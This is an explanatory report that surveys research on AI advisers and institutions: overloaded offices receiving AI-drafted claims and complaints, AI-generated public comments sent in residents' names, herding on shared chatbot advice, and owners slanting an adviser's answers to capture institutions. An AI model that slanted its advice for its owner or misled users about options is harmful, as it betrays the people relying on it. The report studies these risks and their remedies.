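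Professional norms depend on professionals who still know how to do the work, so they would protect the housing office much better in its first year with the adviser than in its tenth.

The case for gradual disempowerment rests mostly on analogies and on trends that have only begun. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that autonomous weapons are still largely in development. The analogy with oil revenue is also imperfect, because that revenue arrives whether or not citizens cooperate, while an office that buys AI advice can cancel the contract, at least while it employs people who could manage without it. The argument is most convincing for institutions that no longer have such people.

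### Has it happened with AI?

None of these AI cases meets the strict definition. Someone deliberately changed Grok's instructions, but there is no sign that any institution made a different decision as a result. JPMorgan's platform influences real votes, but nobody has shown that those votes moved away from the interests of JPMorgan's clients. The chatbots in the Dutch election test favoured two parties, but there is no evidence that anyone intended this.

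A convincing case of capture would start with a dated change in an adviser's answers and proof that someone made the change for their own benefit. Decisions would then have to shift at offices that used the adviser, but not at similar offices that didn't. That comparison requires knowing who took whose advice, and those records can be hard to get even in the closely watched proxy advice industry. Shu had to infer each fund's adviser from the formatting of its official filings. The SEC sued ISS, and a court ordered the firm only in November 2026 to hand over voting data and name its clients for each vote, as Bloomberg's *SEC urges BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street to advise clients on proxy votes* (2026) reports.

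## What happens to institutions when everyone can apply, object and sue with AI help?

A builder can use a chatbot to write a planning application, thousands of residents can use one to object, and members of the planning committee can ask one about the application. In most of the evidence on this, AI drafts a document and a person decides whether to send it, so the AI is closer to an adviser than an agent.

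### Why effort worked as a filter

A resident who spends a Sunday writing to the planning office probably cares about the plan. Effort can also show ability if able people find the task easier than others do, as the economist Michael Spence explained in 1973.

Suppose a freelance job is worth £300 to whoever gets it, and a tailored letter raises an applicant's chances by 20 percentage points. The letter is then worth £60 to the applicant. A good programmer can write it in an hour, which costs her £30 of time, while a poor one needs three hours, which costs £90. Only the good programmer writes the letter, so the employer can tell that she is good without checking its claims. If AI writes the letter for either of them in a minute, they both send one, and the employer can't use the letters to tell them apart.

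The effort required also keeps some people out for bad reasons. Someone who works two jobs or struggles with official English may have a strong case and never submit it.

### An office that can read 1,000 submissions

Imagine a city office that pays compensation claims, with enough staff to read 1,000 a month. At first it receives 1,000 a month, of which 300 are well founded. Then AI makes claims easy to write, and 10,000 arrive each month. Of these, 900 are well founded, because the original 300 are joined by 600 from people who were always entitled to money but never managed to fill in the form.

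| | Claims received | Claims staff read | Well-founded claims found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 1,000 | 300 |
| With AI help, staff read 1,000 at random | 10,000 | 1,000 | 90 |
| With AI help, an AI screen chooses what staff read | 10,000 | 993 | 720 |

In the second row, about 60 of the 90 successful claims come from people who would previously have been shut out. Access has widened in that sense, but the office now helps 210 fewer people a month.

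The screen in the third row passes 80% of well-founded claims and 3% of the others. It would still be useful if it passed 18% of the unfounded claims, because staff who read 1,000 of the claims it passed would find about 305 good ones. But even the third-row screen rejects 180 people who are entitled to money, and no human reads their claims.

When nothing screens out claims, claimants have a reason to send more. Someone who submits ten versions of a claim raises the chance that staff read at least one from 10% to 65%. If everyone does the same, 100,000 claims arrive and each person's chance falls back to about 10%. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a congestion game over officials' attention. It can also happen without AI. After the 2020 American election, activists sent local offices so many public records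 requests that places such as Maricopa County, Arizona, had to take staff away from running elections.

### Job applications

In 2025 LinkedIn reported that job applications had risen 45% in a year, and many people blame AI. The best evidence of how AI affects what employers can learn from an application comes from Freelancer.com, a site where people bid for short jobs such as coding. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured how closely each application fitted the job advertisement and how long the applicant spent on it. Before chatbots, tailoring an application more closely by one standard deviation improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Tailoring also predicted who would complete the job successfully. Once AI writing tools became common, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer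 predicted success.

In April 2023, the site gave some paying members a tool that wrote applications for them. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) is based on records of who used it. The tool wrote 16.8% of applications after its launch, and users mostly sent the text with little or no editing. People whose earlier applications were less tailored improved the most.

Employers could not see which applicants had used the AI tool. The correlation between a tailored application and a reply from the employer fell by 52%. It also fell for applications written without the tool, so people who still tailored their own got less credit for it.

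It is less clear that the tool opened the market to outsiders. Employers began to rely more on reputation scores from past jobs on the site, which newcomers don't have. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and other visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the differences in ability, so employers may have switched to a signal that is harder to fake but not very informative.

Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which applications no longer reveal anything about ability. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, largely because more able workers tend to charge more. The combined gain to workers and employers fell by only 1%. Real applications still revealed something about ability, and Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring, completed jobs or wages during the months they studied.

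### People who sue without a lawyer

For about two decades, people without lawyers accounted for roughly 11% of civil cases in American federal courts, excluding cases brought by prisoners. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that the share had reached 16.8% by the 2025 financial year. The number of these cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490, while the number of cases with lawyers barely changed. Most of the growth was in areas such as civil rights, where the main task at the start is to set out what happened, and almost none was in patent cases.

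Shah and Levy also ran a commercial AI detector on 200 complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit) from each year between 2019 and 2026. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. These figures include complaints written by lawyers.

In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) checked only complaints filed by people without lawyers, looking for three features of AI writing: even sentence lengths, varied vocabulary and words that chatbots overuse. Some older complaints also had these features. After subtracting this baseline rate, Cohen-Sasson estimates that 13.9% of recent complaints not written on a standard court form show signs of AI drafting.

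Many of these plaintiffs seem to be new to the courts. In the sample, 79.4% of flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared before, compared with 70.2% of unflagged complaints. Plaintiffs with flagged complaints were not clearly more likely to have a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who can't afford the filing fee, so there is little sign that AI mainly helped the poorest.

Flagged complaints cited more law, but courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the rest, and the plaintiffs who filed them won no more often. Cohen-Sasson suggests that AI may help people draft complaints without helping them obtain a remedy.

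That may be too pessimistic. Shah and Levy found that in cases brought or defended without a lawyer, settlements within six months of filing more than doubled, from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. Dismissals roughly doubled too, so the odds of settling any one case hardly changed, but many more people reached a settlement. Some of those settlements may have been for very little.

The courts also have more to read. By spring 2025, cases involving people without lawyers were producing 158% more docket entries (such as filings, orders and hearings) per court in their first six months than before AI. There were more cases, and each one produced 38% more entries. Cases with lawyers produced 23% more entries each, perhaps because lawyers use AI too. So far, courts still finish cases as quickly as before.

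Neither study proves that AI caused the increase, because everyone got access to chatbots at about the same time. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that economic hardship and weaker federal enforcement could explain the increase, and that AI detectors are unreliable.

Hardship doesn't explain the rise in cases without lawyers especially well. People who fall behind on their debts usually get sued, but the number of defendants without lawyers fell, and nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs. The share of self-represented cases with a fee waiver also fell, from 42.3% to 35.9%. Weaker enforcement may have contributed to the jump in 2025, but the share of cases without lawyers had already risen to 14.5% in 2024. The AI detector produced one false alarm in 800 older complaints, which suggests that it rarely mistakes ordinary legal writing for AI, though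 it could still miss edited AI text.

### Comments to regulators and grant applications

In June 2025, Southern California's air-quality regulator rejected a plan to charge fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) reports that CiviClick, a company that advertises AI writing tools for campaigns, generated more than 20,000 comments against the plan. The regulator usually gets at most a handful of comments on an item.

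Staff asked a small sample of the supposed senders whether the comments were theirs. Only five replied, and three knew nothing about the messages, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of the newspaper's investigation. CiviClick denies sending messages without consent or using AI to fabricate them. Nobody has established how much of the text AI wrote, because investigators identified the comments by the platform that sent them.

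Insiders thought the comments almost certainly influenced the 7–5 vote. But a federal prosecutor had also threatened to challenge any penalties on gas appliances in court, and many local businesses opposed the plan. The consultant who ran the campaign says it made it easy for people to tell the board what they thought. The campaign contacted more than half a million people from a database, which an ordinary resident with a chatbot could not have done.

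In a similar case in the San Francisco Bay Area, at least ten emails were sent in people's names without their consent, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). The Sierra Club supported the Southern California plan, so it has a stake in the argument, but it took the Bay Area count from the San Francisco Chronicle.

AI also weakens simpler filters, such as length. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments on American AI policy, left out 10,452 comments shorter than two pages because earlier research suggested they would contain little substance. Individuals had written about 80% of them. A chatbot can stretch one paragraph to three pages, so those people could now pass the filter without having anything more to say. It could also help someone with a good point explain it properly.

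For grant applications, it is harder to tell who has gained. Naser (2026), in *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, searches 221,425 summaries of funded British and American projects for words that chatbots overuse. Because the sample includes only funded projects, it can't be used to count the new people who applied and failed. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) includes unsuccessful proposals, but they come from two large research universities, whose staff are not outsiders. The US National Institutes of Health has already responded to AI use, saying in July 2025 that it would not treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicant's own work.

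### When the office uses AI to cope

An office that can't hire more readers has a reason to use AI itself. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that agencies use AI to group comments by the issues they raise. Officials could count form letters as a sign of public feeling without treating each one as new evidence, and flag near-identical AI-written comments sent by one organisation.

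SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that American agencies have begun to experiment with AI when writing rules, and that former officials warn courts could overturn the results. But Shah and Levy note that current guidance bars federal judges from drafting opinions with AI, so judges can't use it to write faster, as plaintiffs can.

Screening favors claimants who can find out what passes. In the compensation office, an unfounded claim had a 3% chance of getting through. Suppose that chance depends only on the wording, and that a claims company can test its drafts on the same model before sending one. With 50 drafts, the company has a 78% chance of finding at least one that passes, compared with 3% for a person who writes a single draft.

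If the office builds its screen on a popular chatbot, the screen may also favour the arguments and phrasing which that chatbot produces. The chatbot's users would then benefit without trying to game the screen, and people who write their own claims would lose out. That would be capture in the broad sense, and it could become capture in the strict sense if a company deliberately exploited the preference. If many offices used the same screen, it could turn the same people away everywhere, as a shared hiring algorithm could. None of the cases above documents this, but they do show the overload that would make an office want a screen.

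Offices could try to block AI text instead. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that detectors become less reliable when the text is lightly edited, and that a strict filter will reject submissions from some genuine citizens. They expect overloaded offices to introduce more complicated forms or paid priority channels. Both would cut the volume of submissions but also bring back the old advantage of people with money and time.

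### Does cheap help narrow the gap?

In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) discuss both advantages and risks, mainly of AI agents. An agent that finds benefits its user is entitled to and fills in the forms would most help people who now give up on the paperwork. But richer users could buy more and better agents, and a well-funded group could run enough of them to overwhelm a public consultation.

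Giving everyone a free AI agent would solve the problem of access, but people's submissions would still differ in quality and number. The Freelancer.com results are encouraging about quality, since the tool helped weaker writers most. Numbers may be harder to equalise, because a tenant has one complaint to file, while a debt-collection company has thousands of lawsuits and can use AI for all of them. Georgetown Law argues in its response that such companies are a more serious threat to the courts than people without lawyers are.

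Still, access was unequal before AI, because some people could pay a lawyer to write a complaint while others sent nothing. Cheap AI help could narrow that gap, even if wealthy people got better help, as long as someone still read the complaints from people who couldn't pay a lawyer.

### AI representatives in a policy discussion

AI agents could also argue on behalf of people who have no time to attend meetings. In the Google DeepMind study *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had 746 Americans try three ways of dividing a budget among four AI safety priorities.

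| Process | What the person did | Average satisfaction (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Debated with four AI agents playing other people | 7.6 |
| AI representative | Gave an interview, then an agent debated for them | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Gave an interview, then one AI wrote the budget | 6.1 |

Participants thought the first two processes were about equally fair, and both fairer than the third. The direct discussion had only one human in it, so the experiment doesn't show how an AI representative compares with a meeting of real people. When asked to imagine such a meeting, participants split evenly between it and being represented by AI.

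Anthis and colleagues used a separate set of 5,947 discussions to test what gives an agent influence. In these discussions, AI played both the people and their representatives. They measured influence by how closely the final budget matched what the represented person wanted. If that person wanted a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the final budget gave 25 to each, the score would be 80 out of 100.

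Agents had more influence when their instructions told them to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Stating a preferred budget in numbers and speaking later both helped too. Telling agents to rely on logic instead of personal stories made no clear difference. The underlying model also mattered, as it did in the GLEE bargaining games. Claude Opus 5 gained the most influence and Mistral Large the least.

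If everyone told their agents to be long-winded and stubborn, the advantage would presumably disappear, as it does when every claimant sends ten versions. But people may choose those settings anyway. In the experiment with real participants, those with less cooperative agents were more inclined to be represented rather than speak for themselves.

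## What would reduce herding and capture without losing good advice?

Some crowding could end without anyone giving anything up. When drivers choose between two identical roads, an even split gives the shortest average trip, and no driver would save time by switching. Problems are harder to fix when the best advice for one person is bad for the group.

The economist Arthur Pigou described a case like this in 1920. In the usual modern version, one road always takes an hour, and the other takes *x* hours when a share *x* of drivers use it. The second road is never slower, so an adviser loyal to each driver recommends it to everyone, and every trip takes an hour. The average trip, in hours, is

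(1 − *x*) × 1 + *x* × *x* = 1 − *x* + *x*²,

which is lowest when *x* is ½. Half the drivers then take 60 minutes and half take 30, for an average of 45. Drivers on the first road lose nothing compared with the jam, but each of them could save half an hour by ignoring the advice.

### Whom should an adviser serve?

Suppose half of all drivers follow an adviser and the rest always take the second road. The result depends on whose time the adviser tries to save.

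| What the adviser tries to shorten | Followers' average trip | Other drivers' trip | Average for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each follower's own trip | 60 min | 60 min | 60 min |
| The average trip of its followers | 52.5 min | 45 min | 48.75 min |
| The average trip of all drivers | 60 min | 30 min | 45 min |

In the last row, the adviser sends all its followers down the slow road, and only the people who ignore it benefit. The adviser would presumably soon lose its followers. In the middle row, it sends half its followers down each road. If they take turns, each saves an average of 7.5 minutes a day compared with the jam.

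The middle row seems the most defensible aim for a commercial adviser, provided the adviser is honest about this. It could tell a driver that today is their turn on the slow road, but it shouldn't pretend that the other road is full. The driver could still save 15 minutes by ignoring the advice, so the arrangement needs some goodwill.

A toll would prevent jams without relying on goodwill. If the toll on the second road is worth 30 minutes of time to drivers, both roads are equally attractive when half the drivers use each. An adviser can then act in each driver's interest without causing a jam. But the toll cancels out the time saved, so drivers gain only if the city spends the money on something they value.

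### Giving people different advice

When everyone wants the same correct answer, giving people different advice need not make anyone worse off. Lu and colleagues simulated 60 readers who judged a news story one after another. 40% of the readers gave the AI more weight than its accuracy justified, and 60% gave it less. Either all the readers saw the same prediction, or each saw a separate prediction that was equally accurate but had independent errors.

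| Accuracy of each AI prediction | Crowd right with one shared prediction | Crowd right with separate predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 85% | 99% |
| 60% | 77% | 88% |

These gains depend on the versions making independent errors, which real models may not do. If all the 85% accurate versions make the same mistake on 5% of stories, every reader gets the same wrong prediction on those stories, however many versions there are. A developer could create more variety by giving some users a weaker model, but those users would get worse advice for the benefit of everyone else, like the drivers on Pigou's slow road.

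Lu and colleagues also simulated calling in an expert when readers were slow to agree, because a crowd usually takes longer to accept a wrong prediction. This worked poorly in the mixed crowd, where readers who trusted the AI too much often produced instant agreement. With the 85% accurate AI, the expert stepped in during only 13% of runs, and the crowd's chance of overcoming a wrong prediction rose from 19% to 31%.

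### Can one set of data produce independent mistakes?

Developers often train their models on much the same data. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask when several models trained on one data set can avoid failing the same person. Their results concern models that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a bank should lend, so the models act as agents rather than advisers.

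Suppose five banks each have a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a particular applicant. The chance that all five reject her is 1 in 100,000 if their errors are independent, but 1 in 10 if they use copies of one model.

Training usually involves some random choices, so training twice on the same data can produce two different models. If an applicant's rejection comes from an unlucky random choice, each bank can retrain the model for itself and will probably avoid the mistake. Let *q* be the chance that one model gets her case wrong. Let *ρ* be the chance that its prediction about her changes when the algorithm gets new data but makes the same random choices. Cohen and colleagues prove that if *q* is below ½, the chance that *k* retrained models all fail her is at most

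(2*q* + √*ρ*)^*k*

for a share of at least 1 − √*ρ* of possible data sets. With *q* = 0.1, *ρ* = 0.01 and five banks, the limit is 0.3⁵, or about one in 400, and it holds for at least 90% of data sets.

An algorithm with stable predictions helps to produce varied models. If new data rarely change a prediction, most of the errors must come from the random choices, and each bank can make those choices again.

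Retraining doesn't help when the data lack the necessary information. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group with good credit, and a model can learn this only from examples of the group's members. A data set of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of including nobody from the group, and every model trained on it may then reject the group's members. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 records, and each further tenfold reduction takes about 2,300 more. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for some problems, no algorithm can avoid this need for extra data.

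The simplest way to get independent errors is to train each bank's model on a separate sample. If the total amount of data is fixed, each model then learns from less of it and will usually be less accurate on its own. The theory doesn't yet cover chatbots' open-ended answers or models built on a shared pretrained model.

### Spreading people out

When space is limited, people have to end up in different places, not just make different mistakes. Ballestero and colleagues tried to achieve this with AI agents by having each model list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random. Two copies of a model gave the same answer 12% of the time, compared with 27% when they simply tried to differ. For two different models, the figure fell from 9% to 4%, close to the 3.5% for people.

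Changing the models' temperature, a setting that controls how random their text is, had less effect. At the highest setting, copies agreed slightly less often, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also agreed less when matching was the goal. Adding randomness everywhere therefore makes it harder to coordinate when people need to make the same choice, such as which side of the road to drive on.

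In that experiment, every valid answer was equally good, but a holidaymaker would not want a city picked at random from a list of 100. An adviser could instead choose at random among options that it rates almost equally. Suppose five hotels score within two points of each other out of 100. If the adviser spreads guests evenly across them, each guest gets a hotel that scores at most two points below the best, and the top hotel is sent 80% fewer people than if the adviser recommended it to everyone.

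Another approach is to send different messages to different users. Ezaki and colleagues did this in groups of 20 GPT agents on two identical roads, giving some agents the tip and warning and the rest the previous day's travel times.

| Agents who got the warning | Average trip |
|---|---|
| 0 | 71 min |
| 5 | 65 min |
| 10 | 69 min |
| 15 | 80 min |
| 20 | 95 min |

About 70% of agents who saw only travel times chose the quieter road, compared with only 4% of those who got the warning. If 30% of agents get the warning and both groups keep choosing at these rates, the share on the quieter road is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.04, or 50%. The real agents split less evenly because their choices still varied together from day to day.

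Warning a minority may also not be worth the effort. In groups of 50, giving everyone the plain tip produced an average trip of 64 minutes. The right mix depends on the model, so a system tuned for one model could fail after an update. The human groups were already close to an even split, so they had little to gain from selective warnings.

### Asking more than one AI

People can also seek variety themselves by consulting several AI advisers. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested panels of one, three and five AI advisers in an experiment with 348 people. Each participant made 50 predictions about one subject: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater wanted to meet a partner again. For each one, they made a first guess, saw the panel's advice and then gave a final answer.

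Three advisers were better than one for income, where average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7%, and for dating, where median accuracy rose from 64% to 68%. The differences for the third subject, reoffending, were not statistically significant. Panels of five were not significantly more accurate than a single adviser for any subject.

Each adviser was a simple statistical model that was right 70% of the time, with GPT-4o writing its explanations. If the advisers' errors had been independent, a majority vote of three would have been right 78% of the time and a majority vote of five 84%. But all the models for a subject learned from the same 500 cases, so they probably shared some errors. Participants also didn't simply follow the majority.

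People found it much harder to keep a correct answer when the panel was unanimous. The table shows how often participants with panels of three kept a correct first guess when most of the advisers were wrong.

| Subject | One adviser agreed with the participant | All three advisers disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 60% | 21% |
| Reoffending | 75% | 42% |
| Dating | 65% | 32% |

Following a unanimous panel was often sensible, though Tsuchiya and Baba call this overreliance. When participants' first guesses about income differed from the panel's majority, their final answers were right 57% of the time if the panel was unanimous and 51% if it was split. With five advisers, people still improved on their first guesses after a four-to-one split but not after a three-to-two split, perhaps because the closer split left them unsure what to do.

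The experiment drew each participant's advisers at random from a pool of at least 30. Outside the experiment, a million people might all consult the same three chatbots. Each person could become more accurate, but they would all share the chatbots' mistakes. Consulting all three also doesn't help a driver find a quiet road if every other driver does the same.

### Making checking visible

Consulting a second AI is only one way to check an answer. In Biswas's simulation, people check less when they see colleagues accept AI answers without checking them. Biswas tested three remedies in a population with a poor AI and hard tasks. The last column shows the average value people lose by not making the best choice, so lower is better.

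| Change | Tasks on which people check | Value lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 0.22 |
| Checking takes less effort | 12% | 0.24 |
| Seeing unchecked use has 60% of its former influence | 17% | 0.20 |
| People also see who checks | 100% | 0.07 |

Making checking visible reduced the overreliance score from 0.49 to zero. But this result assumes that seeing others check influences people more than three times as strongly as seeing them not check (1.0 against 0.3). When seeing others check had a weaker influence, the improvement was only partial, and everyone started checking only when that influence was above a threshold. Nobody has measured whether a real workplace exceeds it.

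Biswas concludes that making checking easier is the weakest remedy because it doesn't counter social pressure. The figures may slightly understate its benefit, because easier checking also raises the value of the best choice, so anyone who still doesn't check falls further short of it. The share of tasks on which people checked did triple.

Visible checking would help most in a profession or on a committee where members have begun to defer to a chatbot. It takes time, which would be wasted if the AI were reliable and the task easy. It also doesn't prevent crowding, because a driver can confirm that a road is quiet just before the other drivers arrive.

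### Who controls the adviser

None of these remedies would stop an adviser's owner from slanting its answers. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) argue that people should have AI agents that act only for them. They expect that companies such as Google, Amazon and OpenAI will otherwise control most agents and be able to use them to favour their own products or those of advertisers. A user's own agent could run on a home computer or an encrypted private server, where the user could see and control what it does.

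Kapoor and colleagues call for public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms don't own. They also want open technical standards that let different companies' agents work together, and market rules that stop platforms from shutting out competitors. The paper argues for these measures but doesn't test them.

Agents loyal to their users would make it harder for an AI's owner to capture an institution through the advice its members take. Loyalty would not prevent shared errors if most of these agents ran on the same model, and a building firm could still fill the web with flattering articles about itself for them to read. It also wouldn't prevent crowding. On Pigou's roads, perfectly loyal agents would send all their users down the second road, and the trip would take everyone an hour.

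Competition between providers has similar limits. Users who discover that an adviser favours its owner can switch to another, though Kapoor and colleagues point out that leaving gets harder once an agent has spent years learning about its user. Competition also does little to reduce herding when the competitors give similar answers, as the four chatbots in the Dutch election test did.

Competition between advisers can undo a useful arrangement. The adviser that split its followers between Pigou's two roads gave them an average trip of 52.5 minutes. A competitor could truthfully promise each of them 45 minutes by always recommending the second road, but if every follower accepted, all their trips would take an hour again.

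### What users should be told

Disclosure can help people judge an adviser without changing who owns it. A chatbot could tell users when its owner has a stake in a firm the chatbot recommends, which would make deliberate capture easier to spot. Lu and colleagues suggest that platforms also show where a crowd's opinion came from, so that later readers don't mistake one repeated AI prediction for many independent judgments. This would not stop the first readers from following a wrong prediction.

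Telling people how many others are getting the same advice can increase crowding instead of reducing it. The warning that led the GPT agents to jam their road was a disclosure of this kind, but the human groups coped well with the same wording. Disclosures therefore need testing on the people or models that will read them.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is concentrating on whether users understand their legal protection. Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026) reports a speech on 19 October by Jessica Rusu, the regulator's chief data, information and intelligence officer. She said the boundary between regulated and unregulated advice was blurring, and that only 40% of people who use AI for advice know they have no recourse if something goes wrong. She said the FCA's answer was to make the existing boundary clear, "not simply to expand our remit".

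That is a reasonable way to protect people from a false sense of security. It might also reduce herding a little, if people who know they have no recourse follow the advice less often. But some of them might then ignore a chatbot's sensible suggestion to diversify. A clearer boundary also doesn't change what general-purpose chatbots recommend, so people who still follow them would be just as likely to buy the same shares.

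### Testing the crowd before release

Ezaki and colleagues recommend testing AI agents in populations and reporting the losses to each kind of participant as well as the average. The developer of an AI adviser could simulate thousands of users who ask the same question, vary how many follow its advice, and compare the results for followers and everyone else. Lu and colleagues would also measure how often the group keeps a correct AI answer and how often it overcomes a wrong one, since a single accuracy figure may not show whether the group ever corrects the AI.

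Tests with many users could catch crowding and shared errors that a test of one user misses. They would be less useful against capture, because an owner can rewrite an adviser's instructions after it passes. Repeating the tests after each change would help, if someone outside the company could run them.

Tests also can't settle whom an adviser should serve. A developer could learn from them that splitting drivers evenly between Pigou's two roads saves 15 minutes on average, but someone would still have to decide who takes the slow road.
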